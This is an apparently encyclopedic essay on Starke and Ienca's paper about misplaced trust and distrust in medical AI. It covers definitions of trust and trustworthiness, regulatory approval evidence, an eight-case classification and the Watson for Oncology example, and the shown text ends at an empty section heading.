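# Starke and Ienca on misplaced trust and distrust in medical AI

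## The dispute over trusting medical AI and Starke's earlier defence of trust

The bioethics article *Misplaced Trust and Distrust: How Not to Engage with Medical Artificial Intelligence*, by Georg Starke and Marcello Ienca, appeared online in October 2022 and in the July 2024 issue of the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*. Both then worked at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and later moved to the Technical University of Munich, where Ienca became professor of the ethics of AI and neuroscience. In the article, they examine how patients and doctors trust or distrust medical AI, meaning programs that help with diagnosis, prognosis or the choice of treatment. They argue that trusting good systems and distrusting bad ones is not enough, because people can do either for the wrong reasons.

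Trust in medical AI became an issue largely because of how such programs work. Starke's doctoral thesis at Basel, *Trusting Black-Box Algorithms* (2022), describes a neural network that predicts which patients with depression will respond to a common type of antidepressant. Developers train it on data from patients whose response they already know. The network starts with more or less random weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. After each round of predictions, the training procedure measures the error J and changes every weight w slightly to reduce it. The new weight is w − λ(dJ/dw), where λ sets the size of the step. Starke's toy network has close to 400 weights, and a real clinical one may have tens or hundreds of millions. The developers know how they built and trained the network but may be unable to tell why it classed a particular patient as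 a non-responder.

An AI system is opaque, and often called a black box, when people cannot follow its reasoning. Opacity differs from commercial secrecy and from a user's ignorance of computing because neither disclosure nor programming lessons would remove it. In a clinic, it raises the questions of who is responsible for a wrong recommendation and what informed consent means when neither doctor nor patient can follow the reasoning. Several writers proposed trust as part of the answer, because people already rely on trust when they cannot check everything, and patients have always had to trust doctors.

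### The 2019 guidelines

The idea also had political backing. The European Commission had set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence with 52 members, only four of them trained ethicists. The group published a draft in December 2018, which received more than 500 comments. It delivered a revised text in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and presented the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical requirement is based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it.

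Bioethicists would probably have found most of this familiar. The principles come largely from AI4People, a framework that condensed 47 recommendations from six international documents into five principles. Four were the classical principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy and justice), and only explicability was new. According to Starke and Ienca, the guidelines made trust central to academic debate about AI, especially in medicine.

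Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, points out that the expert group also used the word "trustworthiness" broadly, asking for it in the designers and organisations behind AI, in the wider social and technical systems around it, and in the technology itself. He accepts that people can trust other people and leaves room for trust in organisations, but he objects to the idea of trust in the technology.

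### Two charges against trusting machines

Joshua Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, uses two examples to distinguish trust from reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month. His plan relies on her doing it again, but he doesn't trust her. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, relies on his GP and also trusts her. She has supported him for 15 years, and he is confident that she will find some way to relieve his pain.

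Philosophers explain the difference between trust and reliance in several ways, and Hatherley thinks AI fails to qualify for trust on all of them. Russell Hardin holds that I trust you only if I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine. Annette Baier and Karen Jones hold that trust involves expecting goodwill. An AI system has no motives, so it can offer neither. Other philosophers hold that trusting someone means judging that they ought to do what they are trusted to do, which places an obligation on them. But if an AI system misses a fatal illness, it makes no sense to blame the system, so people hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Hatherley also distinguishes trust from confidence, since he is certain that the sun will rise tomorrow but does not trust it to. He thinks the European experts should speak of "reliable AI"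 instead of "trustworthy AI".

He thinks the dispute is about more than terminology. Once a system outperforms clinicians, he argues, they will have a duty to defer to it, and patients' most important decisions will depend on something that cannot have a trusting relationship with them.

Ryan reaches the same conclusion by separating the components of trust. People can have confidence in an AI system, it can be competent, and they can be vulnerable to what it does. But it cannot act from goodwill or a sense of commitment, and it can only disappoint them, as a broken lift does, not betray them like a friend who gives away a secret. On the "rational" account, people could trust AI, because trust is a prediction about behaviour. Ryan replies with the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but it would be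 strange to say that they trust him. DeCamp and Tilburt, writing on medicine in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2019, called applying trust to AI a "category error", a phrase that Starke quotes.

The other charge is that talk of trusting AI does harm, and it would stand even if the first charge failed. It is linked to ethics washing, the use of ethical language to make a product or policy look responsible without changing it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, made both charges. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (2019), he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and said that the story around it served to develop future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations". He warned that robust AI would only make an unscrupulous company better at behaving badly, though he still thought the guidelines were the best text on the subject anywhere. Times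 Higher Education reported that he told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debate to delay or avoid regulation. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, two members of the group threatened to withdraw if certain concerns about long-term risks stayed in the document, and those concerns were reduced to a hint in a footnote.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers and concludes that no one can trust AI. She adds that no one should need to, because engineers can build AI for accountability. After every death caused by a driverless car, she writes, the world has known within a week what the car's sensors registered and why it acted as it did. She fears that companies can avoid liability by presenting their systems as responsible agents and shifting the blame onto them. Ryan shares this fear,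 and DeCamp and Tilburt stress that responsibility for mistakes in medicine is already hard to apportion.

Bryson is persuasive about what should happen after an accident, but she has less to offer patients before one. A hospital may learn from test results how often a system errs, but most patients will have to take the hospital's word for it, and logs are of little use until something has gone wrong.

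### The reply in *Intentional machines*

*Intentional machines* (2022), which Starke wrote with Rik van den Brule, Bernice Elger and Pim Haselager, responded to both charges. It appeared online in *Bioethics* in 2021 and forms chapter 3 of Starke's thesis. Van den Brule and Haselager had earlier run experiments on how people come to trust robots, which helps explain why the article draws as much on psychology as on philosophy.

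Starke and colleagues start from the premise that trust is possible only if the person who trusts knows something but not everything, and has something to lose. Medical AI meets both conditions. As an example of the risk, they cite IBM's Watson, which produced incorrect and dangerous treatment suggestions for cancer patients. They note that meeting these conditions does not show that trust would be justified.

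They raise three objections to the sceptics. First, people ordinarily speak of trusting bridges, cars, governments and health systems, so if the meaning of a word is mostly its use, the sceptics have defined trust too narrowly. Second, theories of trust based on motives are only one kind among several, and Onora O'Neill doubts that trust needs goodwill. Third, researchers on human–computer interaction have studied trust in machines for decades, and the sceptics seem to disregard that work.

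Then they grant, for the sake of argument, that motives do matter. On this assumption, trust in AI can take a weak form or a strong one. In the weak form, a patient trusts a system indirectly, because she trusts the people who developed and regulate it. The authors concede that this may be only reliance rather than proper trust. The strong form requires the machine itself to count as some kind of agent, and for that they draw on an essay about the Berlin key by the sociologist Bruno Latour.

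Tenants in Berlin used this key in the first half of the twentieth century. After unlocking the street door, a tenant could not pull the key back out. She had to push it through the keyhole to the other side, go in, and lock the door behind her before she could remove it. The shape of the key ensured that the door was locked, as the landlord wanted, without the landlord being there. Latour concluded that such an object not only passes on its owner's wishes but also plays a part of its own in the relation between landlord and tenant, and he was willing to call it a social actor. Starke and colleagues say the same of AI. In their view, a medical system has intentions in a weak sense, because of the people and institutions that shaped it, although it does not develop them on its own. They admit that this rests on the "rather strong assumption" that one can reasonably attribute agency to AI.

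The constructive half of the article draws on Daniel Dennett's three stances for predicting what a thing will do. An observer can consider its physical make-up, its design, or the aims it would have if treated as an agent. Starke and colleagues pair the physical stance with a system's reliability, the design stance with its competence, and the intentional stance with its intentions.

The authors illustrate reliability with a program that helps physicians detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during a colonoscopy. The same example can also illustrate competence and intentions. A system is reliable if it performs its function under stated conditions for a stated time. If the program gives the most accurate diagnoses available but tends to freeze halfway through the procedure, the physician has reason to distrust its reliability. Competence concerns how well the program performs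 when it is running properly, including how many adenomas it misses, how often it flags healthy tissue, and how both rates compare with those of trained physicians. Under intentions, the authors include conflicts of interest, systematic bias and secrecy about how a system came about. For example, the program might run smoothly and score well, but its manufacturer might earn money on every growth a physician removes and have tuned it to flag doubtful spots. Or it might miss more adenomas in one ethnic group because the developers had little data on that group. An average accuracy figure could hide either problem. Explainability helps with such problems because it bears on why a system behaves as it does.

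The three dimensions can vary independently, so a user might think well of a system's intentions but poorly of its reliability, and be lukewarm about its competence. How much each dimension matters depends on the use and the user. Research on how people judge one another suggests why intentions should be a separate dimension. In a 1946 experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch gave students lists of a person's traits that differed in whether they included "warm" or "cold". Students described the warm, intelligent person as wise and the cold, intelligent one as sly.

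### Whether the reply answers Hatherley

Starke's earlier defence mostly changes the meaning of "trust". Its appeal to ordinary language has some force against Metzinger, who wrote that only humans can be trustworthy. It does little against Hatherley, who sets aside trust in groups and institutions and discusses only trust between persons. Latour's example of the key does not answer Hatherley either, because he asks whether the trusted party cares about this patient and can bear an obligation to her. A key can do neither, and the weak intentions of an AI system do not add either capacity. People are responsible for conflicts of interest and biased data, so the third dimension of trust looks very much like indirect trust in developers, which Ryan readily accepts.

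Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) reached roughly this position in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*. They interviewed 20 people involved with software that helps diagnose rare diseases from photographs of faces. Hallowell and colleagues share Metzinger's worry about a category mistake but also accept Starke's point about everyday speech. On their reading, someone who says she trusts a bridge is indirectly trusting the people who designed and built it.

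In the closing chapter of the thesis, Starke concludes that trust in medical AI is defensible if one respects how people use the word "trust" and does not presuppose an insurmountable difference between human and non-human actors. Hatherley rejects the second condition, so Starke overstates his result when he writes a few pages later that he has "refuted" the conceptual objections.

The model is useful even to someone who agrees with Hatherley about the word "trust". "Reliable AI" is a weak standard if it means only that a system works and is usually right, and the adenoma program that serves its manufacturer could meet it. Starke also thinks his model improves on three rivals. One treats trust as a leap of faith, which he finds too coarse for ethical analysis. Another includes a simple form of trust that involves no judgement of trustworthiness, and the third offers a list of reliability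 indicators that he finds too formulaic. He may be right about all three, but his own model leaves open how to weigh its dimensions against one another, and the article calls for minimum thresholds on each without setting any.

The authors reply briefly to the charge of ethics washing. They say that justified trust requires scrutiny and regulation and is no "naïve embrace of authority". This describes their recommendations fairly, though it would not stop a company from misusing the word "trust". In the thesis, Starke grants that the sceptics' warnings have "much merit".

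### The change of method in 2022

The article with Ienca grew out of a section of that closing chapter but takes a different approach. Starke and Ienca observe that sociologists, philosophers, neuroscientists and psychologists have long disagreed about what trust is, and that AI ethics is unlikely to settle the question. Because doctors, developers and regulators need guidance anyway, Starke and Ienca offer no full theory of trust and instead work from cases in which trust or distrust plainly goes wrong, such as a patient with lung cancer who follows a charlatan's advice because of aggressive online advertising. They describe the result as a limiting framework and cite Aristotle's advice to make a rough sketch first and fill it in later.

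Starke and Ienca's 2022 article keeps much of the earlier defence. It still bases trust on an assessment of the system, and trustworthiness, meaning the properties that justify trusting a system with a task, remains central. The earlier article had already noted that gullible people trust the untrustworthy and cautious people withhold warranted trust, and the 2022 article makes these errors its subject. Ethics washing is now one of the motives for the project, since Starke and Ienca hope that attention to trustworthiness will help expose breaches of trust.

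Starke and Ienca drop Latour and the argument for machine agency. They keep the three dimensions only in a short passage, which puts "intentions" in quotation marks and attributes them to the developers. They instead organise the cases using a working definition from Philip Nickel, on which trusting an AI system means giving it discretion over a medical question, and a distinction between internal and external trustworthiness.

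By starting from failures of trust, Starke and Ienca can set aside much of the earlier dispute, but not all of it. Ryan had already concluded that if AI cannot be trusted at all, all trust in AI is misplaced. Starke and Ienca need some trust in AI to be well placed so that they can compare the failures with it. They therefore depend on a definition of trust that covers what Ryan would call reliance.

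## How the paper defines trust, distrust and trustworthiness

### The working definition

Starke and Ienca start from a standard form in the philosophy of trust: X trusts Y with regard to Z. The Z matters because people rarely trust anyone in every respect. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, give the example of a friend you trust on microbiology but would never ask to post a letter. In medicine, X might be a doctor or a patient, Y a program that reads skin images, and Z judging whether a mole is malignant. Someone can trust the program to make that judgement without trusting it to choose the treatment.

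The paper takes its account of what the truster does from Philip Nickel, who describes trust in medical AI as giving it discretionary authority, meaning permission to settle a question that no rule answers in advance. A doctor gives a program this authority if she lets its risk score decide which patients get extra care, but not if she works through every diagnosis herself before acting on its answer, however often she consults it. On Nickel's account, she gives the system this authority because she expects it to do its job and thinks it ought to. The obligation to meet that expectation falls on the people who built and deployed the system, so Nickel can speak of trust in AI without attributing goodwill to a machine. He leaves open whether such trust is really trust in those people.

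Starke and Ienca keep Nickel's idea of discretion but make two changes. Nickel wrote about clinicians, whereas they define trust for any "AI user", and most of their cases concern patients. They also replace Nickel's expectations with an assessment. They define trust in medical AI as a user's disposition to give an AI system discretionary power over a medically relevant task, based on a cognitive assessment of the system.

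The definition is a little awkward to extend to patients, who often have no discretion to hand over because the hospital chooses the software and the doctor decides how far to follow it. Patients may never learn that an algorithm influenced their diagnosis, as Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*. The definition fits best when a patient consults a program directly, or must decide whether to accept a recommendation she knows came from one.

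Ferrario and colleagues propose a model of trust that helps to show what the assessment adds. In their model, "simple trust" is the willingness to rely on someone or something without gathering further information. A small child trusts its mother in this way, and so does a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to his hotel. "Reflective trust" is the belief that the other party is trustworthy. The belief may be false, and it may not change how a person acts. Two colleagues from countries that have been at war may each conclude from experience that the other is trustworthy, and still be unable to stop checking on each other. "Paradigmatic trust" combines this belief with the willingness to rely on the other party without gathering further information.

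Starke and Ienca summarise this model slightly differently, since their version of reflective trust already includes ceding control over a decision. Their own notion of trust comes closest to paradigmatic trust as originally defined, but it is stricter because the willingness to rely on something must be "based on" the belief that it is trustworthy. A data scientist who believes an AI model is trustworthy, but relies on it unchecked only because her deadline leaves no time for tests, does not meet this condition. The condition prepares for the paper's main claim that the reasons for trust matter as well as its object.

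Taken strictly, these definitions imply that a person who hands over a decision without assessing the system at all does not trust it, yet Starke and Ienca later count trust for the sake of convenience as misplaced trust. Perhaps they think even a very poor assessment is enough for trust, but they do not say how good it has to be. Philosophers have since treated that as a separate problem. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, for example, examines what would justify a physician in believing that a sepsis prediction program is trustworthy.

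### Distrust

Starke and Ienca follow Russell Hardin in giving distrust the same form as trust. X distrusts Y with regard to Z because X judges Y untrustworthy in that respect. Distrust is therefore more than the absence of trust. A nurse who has never heard of a sepsis program neither trusts nor distrusts it, but a colleague who has seen it raise false alarms all week may well distrust it.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, found some support for this separation. In an online experiment, 1,485 participants observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them on the most widely used trust questionnaire, which has seven items on trust and five on distrust. The ratings fitted a model with two factors, although the questionnaire's designers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. All the distrust items use negative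 wording, so part of the separation may come from how people respond to negative statements, but an earlier study of the questionnaire in automation also found two factors. A hospital whose staff have little trust in a new program still needs to know whether they have judged it to be bad or have not yet formed a view.

### Internal trustworthiness

Starke and Ienca borrow the distinction between internal and external trustworthiness from computer science. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call an AI model trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if the model can keep that contract. The contract is whatever the user counts on, such as accuracy or equal treatment of racial groups. Trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, a researcher can measure users' trust, make the model better or worse, and measure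 their trust again. If people trust a program because of its attractive interface, they will still trust it when its accuracy falls, so their trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when a user understands the system's actual reasoning and finds that it matches her idea of how the system should reason. They compare it to trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses.

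Starke and Ienca say they use the work of Jacovi and colleagues "loosely". Jacovi and colleagues mainly explain how people come to trust a model, whereas Starke and Ienca turn the two sources of trust into two kinds of trustworthiness that one can look for in a system. Internal trustworthiness rests on reasoning that people can explain and that fits human reasoning, while external trustworthiness rests on observed behaviour. Starke and Ienca see this distinction as complementing the three dimensions of *Intentional machines*.

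The adaptation is less straightforward for internal trustworthiness, because whether a system's reasoning makes sense depends partly on who is judging it. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but Jacovi and colleagues say that a layperson who does not know what good reasoning looks like in a specialist task will gain no intrinsic trust from it. A cardiologist might gain some. Internal trustworthiness then seems to be more a relation between the tree and its reader than a property of the tree. Starke and Ienca come close to accepting this when they write that internal trustworthiness depends on successful communication as well as disclosure.

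Disclosure is not enough because, as with Starke's antidepressant network, a user may see every weight and still not follow the reasoning. An explanation can also be accurate and easy to follow but deal with features irrelevant to the user. Starke and Ienca warn that explainability can hide a model's poor training or a biased model's unethical decisions, and they think attention to communication can help avoid this.

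That seems optimistic, since an explanation can persuade people without being accurate. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, observe that developers often explain an opaque algorithm with a second algorithm, whose output may be an appealing heatmap or decision tree. The user then has to trust that the second algorithm represents the first correctly. Sagona and colleagues note that most explanation methods use a simpler model that only approximates the original, so they doubt that explanations will improve trust. They expect a record of safety and effectiveness to matter more, as it has for acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose precise mechanism remains unclear. They argue this without testing how clinicians behave, but Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

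Starke and Ienca rely on two simulation-based surveys. Diprose and colleagues (2020) studied physicians' understanding of and trust in a hypothetical risk calculator. Alam and Mueller (2021) examined how explanations affected patients' satisfaction with and trust in AI diagnostic systems, and Starke and Ienca conclude from this study that the context and manner of an explanation often affect both. They also say the surveys make it plausible that a model can become more trustworthy by aligning with human reasoning. That does not follow, because the surveys were about how far people trust a system, and Starke and Ienca insist that people can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. In the same sentence as the claim about alignment, they switch to "perceived" internal trustworthiness, which is closer to what such surveys can show.

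### External trustworthiness and computational reliabilism

Most patients cannot judge a system's reasoning, so they need evidence of how it behaves. Starke and Ienca say that rigorous evaluation and proper regulation support external trustworthiness, and they include checks on whether results are fair across protected groups. For Jacovi and colleagues, extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation. The test cases must resemble the cases the system will be used on, so good results at one hospital may poorly predict how it performs at another with different patients.

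For more specific criteria, Starke and Ienca turn to computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek developed for computer simulations and Durán and Jongsma applied to medical AI. Its central claim is that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the steps. Medical staff could therefore be justified in accepting the dose that an opaque program calculates for chemotherapy. Four indicators show whether an algorithm is reliable:

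- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which helps researchers find out whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor idealisation;
- its history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of specialists who evaluate and approve it.

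Starke and Ienca describe the last of these as the system's "alignment with expert knowledge", which sounds rather like internal trustworthiness. Durán and Jongsma are also somewhat inconsistent about the boundary. They say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

Durán and Jongsma also limit what reliability can justify. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a physician may be justified in believing the algorithm without being justified in acting on its result, and that nobody should follow its recommendations blindly. Starke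 and Ienca need the four criteria to justify more, because they define trust as letting the system settle the question. The criteria may support giving the system discretion over whether the baby is at risk, but they offer much less support for letting it decide on the antibiotics.

### Approval in place of assessment

Starke and Ienca accept that patients may be unable to check any of this. They say a patient may then go by a formal criterion, such as approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) "based on suitably shaped randomized-controlled trials".

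This is reasonable in principle. Jacovi and colleagues accept that non-experts can gain extrinsic trust through an expert's opinion, though they add that whether the expert deserves trust is a question about trust between people. Their causal test also gives a sensible result here. If the regulator would have rejected a worse system, the patient's trust depends on the system's quality even though she has never examined it.

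However, few AI devices have had such trials. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The available counts of devices with randomised trials cover earlier versions of the list. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found randomised trials for six, or just under 1%. A review of 903 devices up to August 2024, cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, found that 24% had no clinical performance study and that 2% of the investigations were randomised trials. A later census runs to 5 December 2025 and gives its main result in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

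The main reason is how most devices reach the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the FDA determines that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that 924 of 950 devices, or 97%, had taken this route by June 2024. Of the 717 radiology devices with available documents, 33 had undergone prospective testing. A patient can usually infer from clearance that the program is comparable to an earlier one.

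US law exempts certain programs that advise health professionals from clearance, provided, among other things, that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. In effect, Congress accepted something like internal trustworthiness in place of external checks. The EMA is mostly the wrong body for European patients to look to, because it evaluates medicines, while AI devices enter the market with a CE mark.

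Not every device needs a randomised trial. For a program that measures the size of a tumour, comparison with expert measurements may be enough. But some clinical testing seems to matter, since *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* also reports that devices approved without clinical validation are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. So a careful patient would have to ask what evidence the regulator had seen, which is close to the assessment that approval was supposed to spare her.

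### The reply on ethics washing

Starke and Ienca also use the distinction between trust and trustworthiness to answer the charge of ethics washing. A company can increase trust through marketing without improving its product, so people's trust in a system is not evidence that they should trust it. Starke and Ienca want ethical debate to focus instead on internal and external trustworthiness, which they hope will help expose breaches of trust. Jacovi and colleagues likewise distinguish pursuing trust from pursuing trustworthiness, and suspect that some organisations will ignore the difference between warranted and unwarranted trust unless regulation requires them to respect it.

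The reply works against a company that advertises its users' confidence. It is less effective against Metzinger, who objected to the label "trustworthy AI". Companies can misuse talk of trustworthiness just as easily, for instance by presenting a 510(k) clearance as if it were based on a clinical trial. Starke and Ienca's criteria at least give critics specific things to ask for, such as validation data, results for different groups of patients and a record of past failures. But the article ends with an appeal to the producers of AI ethics guidelines, who cannot compel a company to disclose any of this.

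## Eight ways to place trust and distrust

Starke and Ienca classify attitudes to medical AI by whether the person trusts or distrusts the system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person has a right reason for their attitude. This gives eight combinations, of which they consider only two justified. They illustrate each of the eight with a physician, or someone posing as one, and an AI system.

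| Case | Example with a physician | Example with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the trustworthy for a right reason | The patient considers the physician's education, experience and licence | The patient considers the system's validation, robustness, track record and fit with expert knowledge, or its regulatory approval | Justified |
| Trusting the trustworthy for a wrong reason | The physician is a remote friend of the patient's sister-in-law | The system is convenient to use | Misplaced |
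| Trusting the untrustworthy for a right reason | A charlatan's advice on lung cancer happens to match professional guidelines | A system that falls short of evaluation standards gives one patient a sound recommendation | Misplaced |
| Trusting the untrustworthy for a wrong reason | Aggressive online advertising wins the patient over | The developers' aggressive marketing wins the user over | Misplaced |
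| Distrusting the trustworthy for a right reason | A good physician departs from guidelines in one case | A tested and approved system gives one dangerous, outlying answer | Misplaced |
| Distrusting the trustworthy for a wrong reason | The physician is Black and the patient is racist | The user is an antisemite who thinks the company's Jewish head belongs to a world conspiracy | Misplaced |
| Distrusting the untrustworthy for a right reason | The patient knows that a charlatan lacks training and ignores guidelines | A patient from an ethnic minority knows that the developers trained the system only on other populations | Justified |
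| Distrusting the untrustworthy for a wrong reason | The bad practitioner is Black and the patient is racist | The user believes, without grounds, that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal | Misplaced |

Trust in a good system can turn out equally well whatever the reason for it. The patient who studied the evidence and the patient who trusted the program because it was convenient both get a reasonable drug recommendation, but the second has learned nothing about whether the program's recommendations are good.

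In the lung cancer example, the charlatan is equally untrustworthy whether the patient is impressed by his advice or by his advertising. A "right" reason here seems to mean a relevant kind of reason. Agreement with the European Society for Medical Oncology, unlike an advertisement, has some bearing on the quality of medical advice. "Right" cannot mean "sufficient", since one piece of sound advice does not show that a charlatan is reliable.

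The same distinction applies to distrust. A dangerous answer is a relevant reason for caution, but Starke and Ienca think it would be a mistake to disregard a generally good system because of it. Prejudice is not a relevant reason, though they remark that their racist and antisemitic examples are less far-fetched than they should be. If prejudice keeps a patient away from a practitioner or system that really is bad, she avoids harm by luck. The minority patient, by contrast, has found a real weakness, because a system may give misleading results for people unlike those in its training data. She can be right to distrust its diagnosis of her even if it works well for others.

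### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, is the only real system Starke and Ienca name in the eight cases. They use it as an example of an untrustworthy system that may still give a particular patient good advice. They write that it suggested "too aggressive" treatments and cite STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), a news report about two internal IBM presentations.

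The report's one detailed example is a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding, for whom Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. The recommendation was dangerous for this patient in particular, which is a different fault from treating cancer too aggressively, and the report does not describe the treatments as too aggressive. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York hospital that trained Watson, said it believed the case came from system testing and involved no real patient. The presentations did not mention any patient who had come to harm.

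*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a STAT investigation reprinted in Scientific American, offers a closer match. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that Watson sometimes recommended taxane chemotherapy for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used it only when the cancer had spread. Watson displayed a supporting study, but the patients in it had cancer that had spread, and Watson could not explain why it had chosen the drug for a patient whose cancer had not.

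The slip does not damage the argument, because Starke and Ienca only need an example of a system that was unreliable overall but sometimes right. Watson's advice agreed with that of local oncologists in about 33% of cases at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy it. Elsewhere, agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers. According to STAT, one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer on invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. According to one presentation, IBM's studies of agreement with doctors had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

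Watson also illustrates trust won by marketing. IBM executives said the system learned from real patients. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a physician described Watson to patients as a "worldwide consultation", although its recommendations came from doctors at a single American hospital. But Jupiter's purchase does not show that it trusted Watson. Another doctor there told IBM that Jupiter had bought the system partly for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

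Doctors at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time, which came much closer to giving it discretionary power. A manager whose company owned most of the hospital said patients benefited because generalists with little cancer training would otherwise have treated them. If he was right, whether Watson deserved trust depended partly on the care patients would have received without it, and a yes-or-no question about trustworthiness omits that comparison.

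### Why a good outcome is not enough

Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who guesses correctly has a true belief but does not know the answer, because she has no justification for it. Starke and Ienca apply this idea to trust. The system's trustworthiness corresponds to truth, and having the right reason to trust it corresponds to justification. A patient who trusts a trustworthy program because it is convenient is therefore like someone who guesses correctly.

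In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. In his best-known example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was justified and true, but he doesn't seem to have known it. Philosophers still disagree about the solution, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*. Starke and Ienca reply that the three conditions may be necessary even if they are not sufficient, which is all their argument needs to show that having the right object is not enough.

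Starke and Ienca's classification leaves a gap in the cases they call justified. Carter's *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* describes a Gettier case for trust between people. Inspector Pazzi asks a museum curator, Dr Fell, to help him catch an art thief, knowing that Fell has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be Fell's lover, and Fell tosses a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi. The coin lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi's trust was competent and successful, but it succeeded through luck. Carter calls trust "apt" only when it succeeds because of the truster's competence.

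Something similar could happen with medical AI if a patient relies on a good trial of a program, unaware that the company has since replaced it. The new program is also good and has passed its own trial, which she has never heard of. She trusts a trustworthy system for a relevant reason, so the table's three questions put her in the justified group, even though her evidence is about the old program. Starke and Ienca can exclude her because they also ask whether a person trusts a system "due to" its trustworthiness, which is close to the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues.

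The analogy with knowledge also does not explain why a patient who got the right drug should care how she came to trust the program. Starke and Ienca explain this with rule-consequentialism, the view that people should judge rules by their consequences and individual actions by the rules. They quote George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". A patient who trusts whatever system is convenient does well if that system is good, but the same habit would lead her to trust a bad system that was just as convenient, with potentially devastating results.

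Starke and Ienca cite no evidence for this prediction about behaviour. If a hospital offers only programs that specialists have vetted, a patient who picks the easiest may never come across a bad one. The argument is stronger for patients who choose health apps themselves. Even in the hospital, somebody has to vet the software properly, so the rule would still apply to the people who select it.

### Why the errors are not equally bad

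Starke and Ienca think some of the six errors are worse than others. Someone who acts on an untrustworthy adviser's one good recommendation is unlikely to be harmed on that occasion, but someone led to a dangerous treatment by advertising may well be. A person who distrusts a good AI system mainly harms herself, by going without a useful tool. A patient who distrusts a good physician because he is Black harms herself too, but she also wrongs the physician. Starke and Ienca see no equivalent wrong to an AI system because they assume that nobody can harm one, though they add "yet" in brackets.

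Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice helps explain how the physician is wronged. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes it, a prejudiced hearer gives a speaker less credibility than he deserves and so wrongs him as a person who knows things. Fricker's example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose truthful testimony the jury dismisses. A racist patient discounts the physician's medical knowledge in much the same way.

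The contrast between physicians and AI is less sharp than Starke and Ienca suggest. An antisemitic user wrongs the head of the company, though he cannot wrong the software. Racism towards a bad practitioner is still racism, even when it happens to protect the patient. This is another reason to count distrust of the untrustworthy as misplaced when it comes from prejudice, since the rule-consequentialist argument covers only the risk to the patient.

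### Three difficult cases

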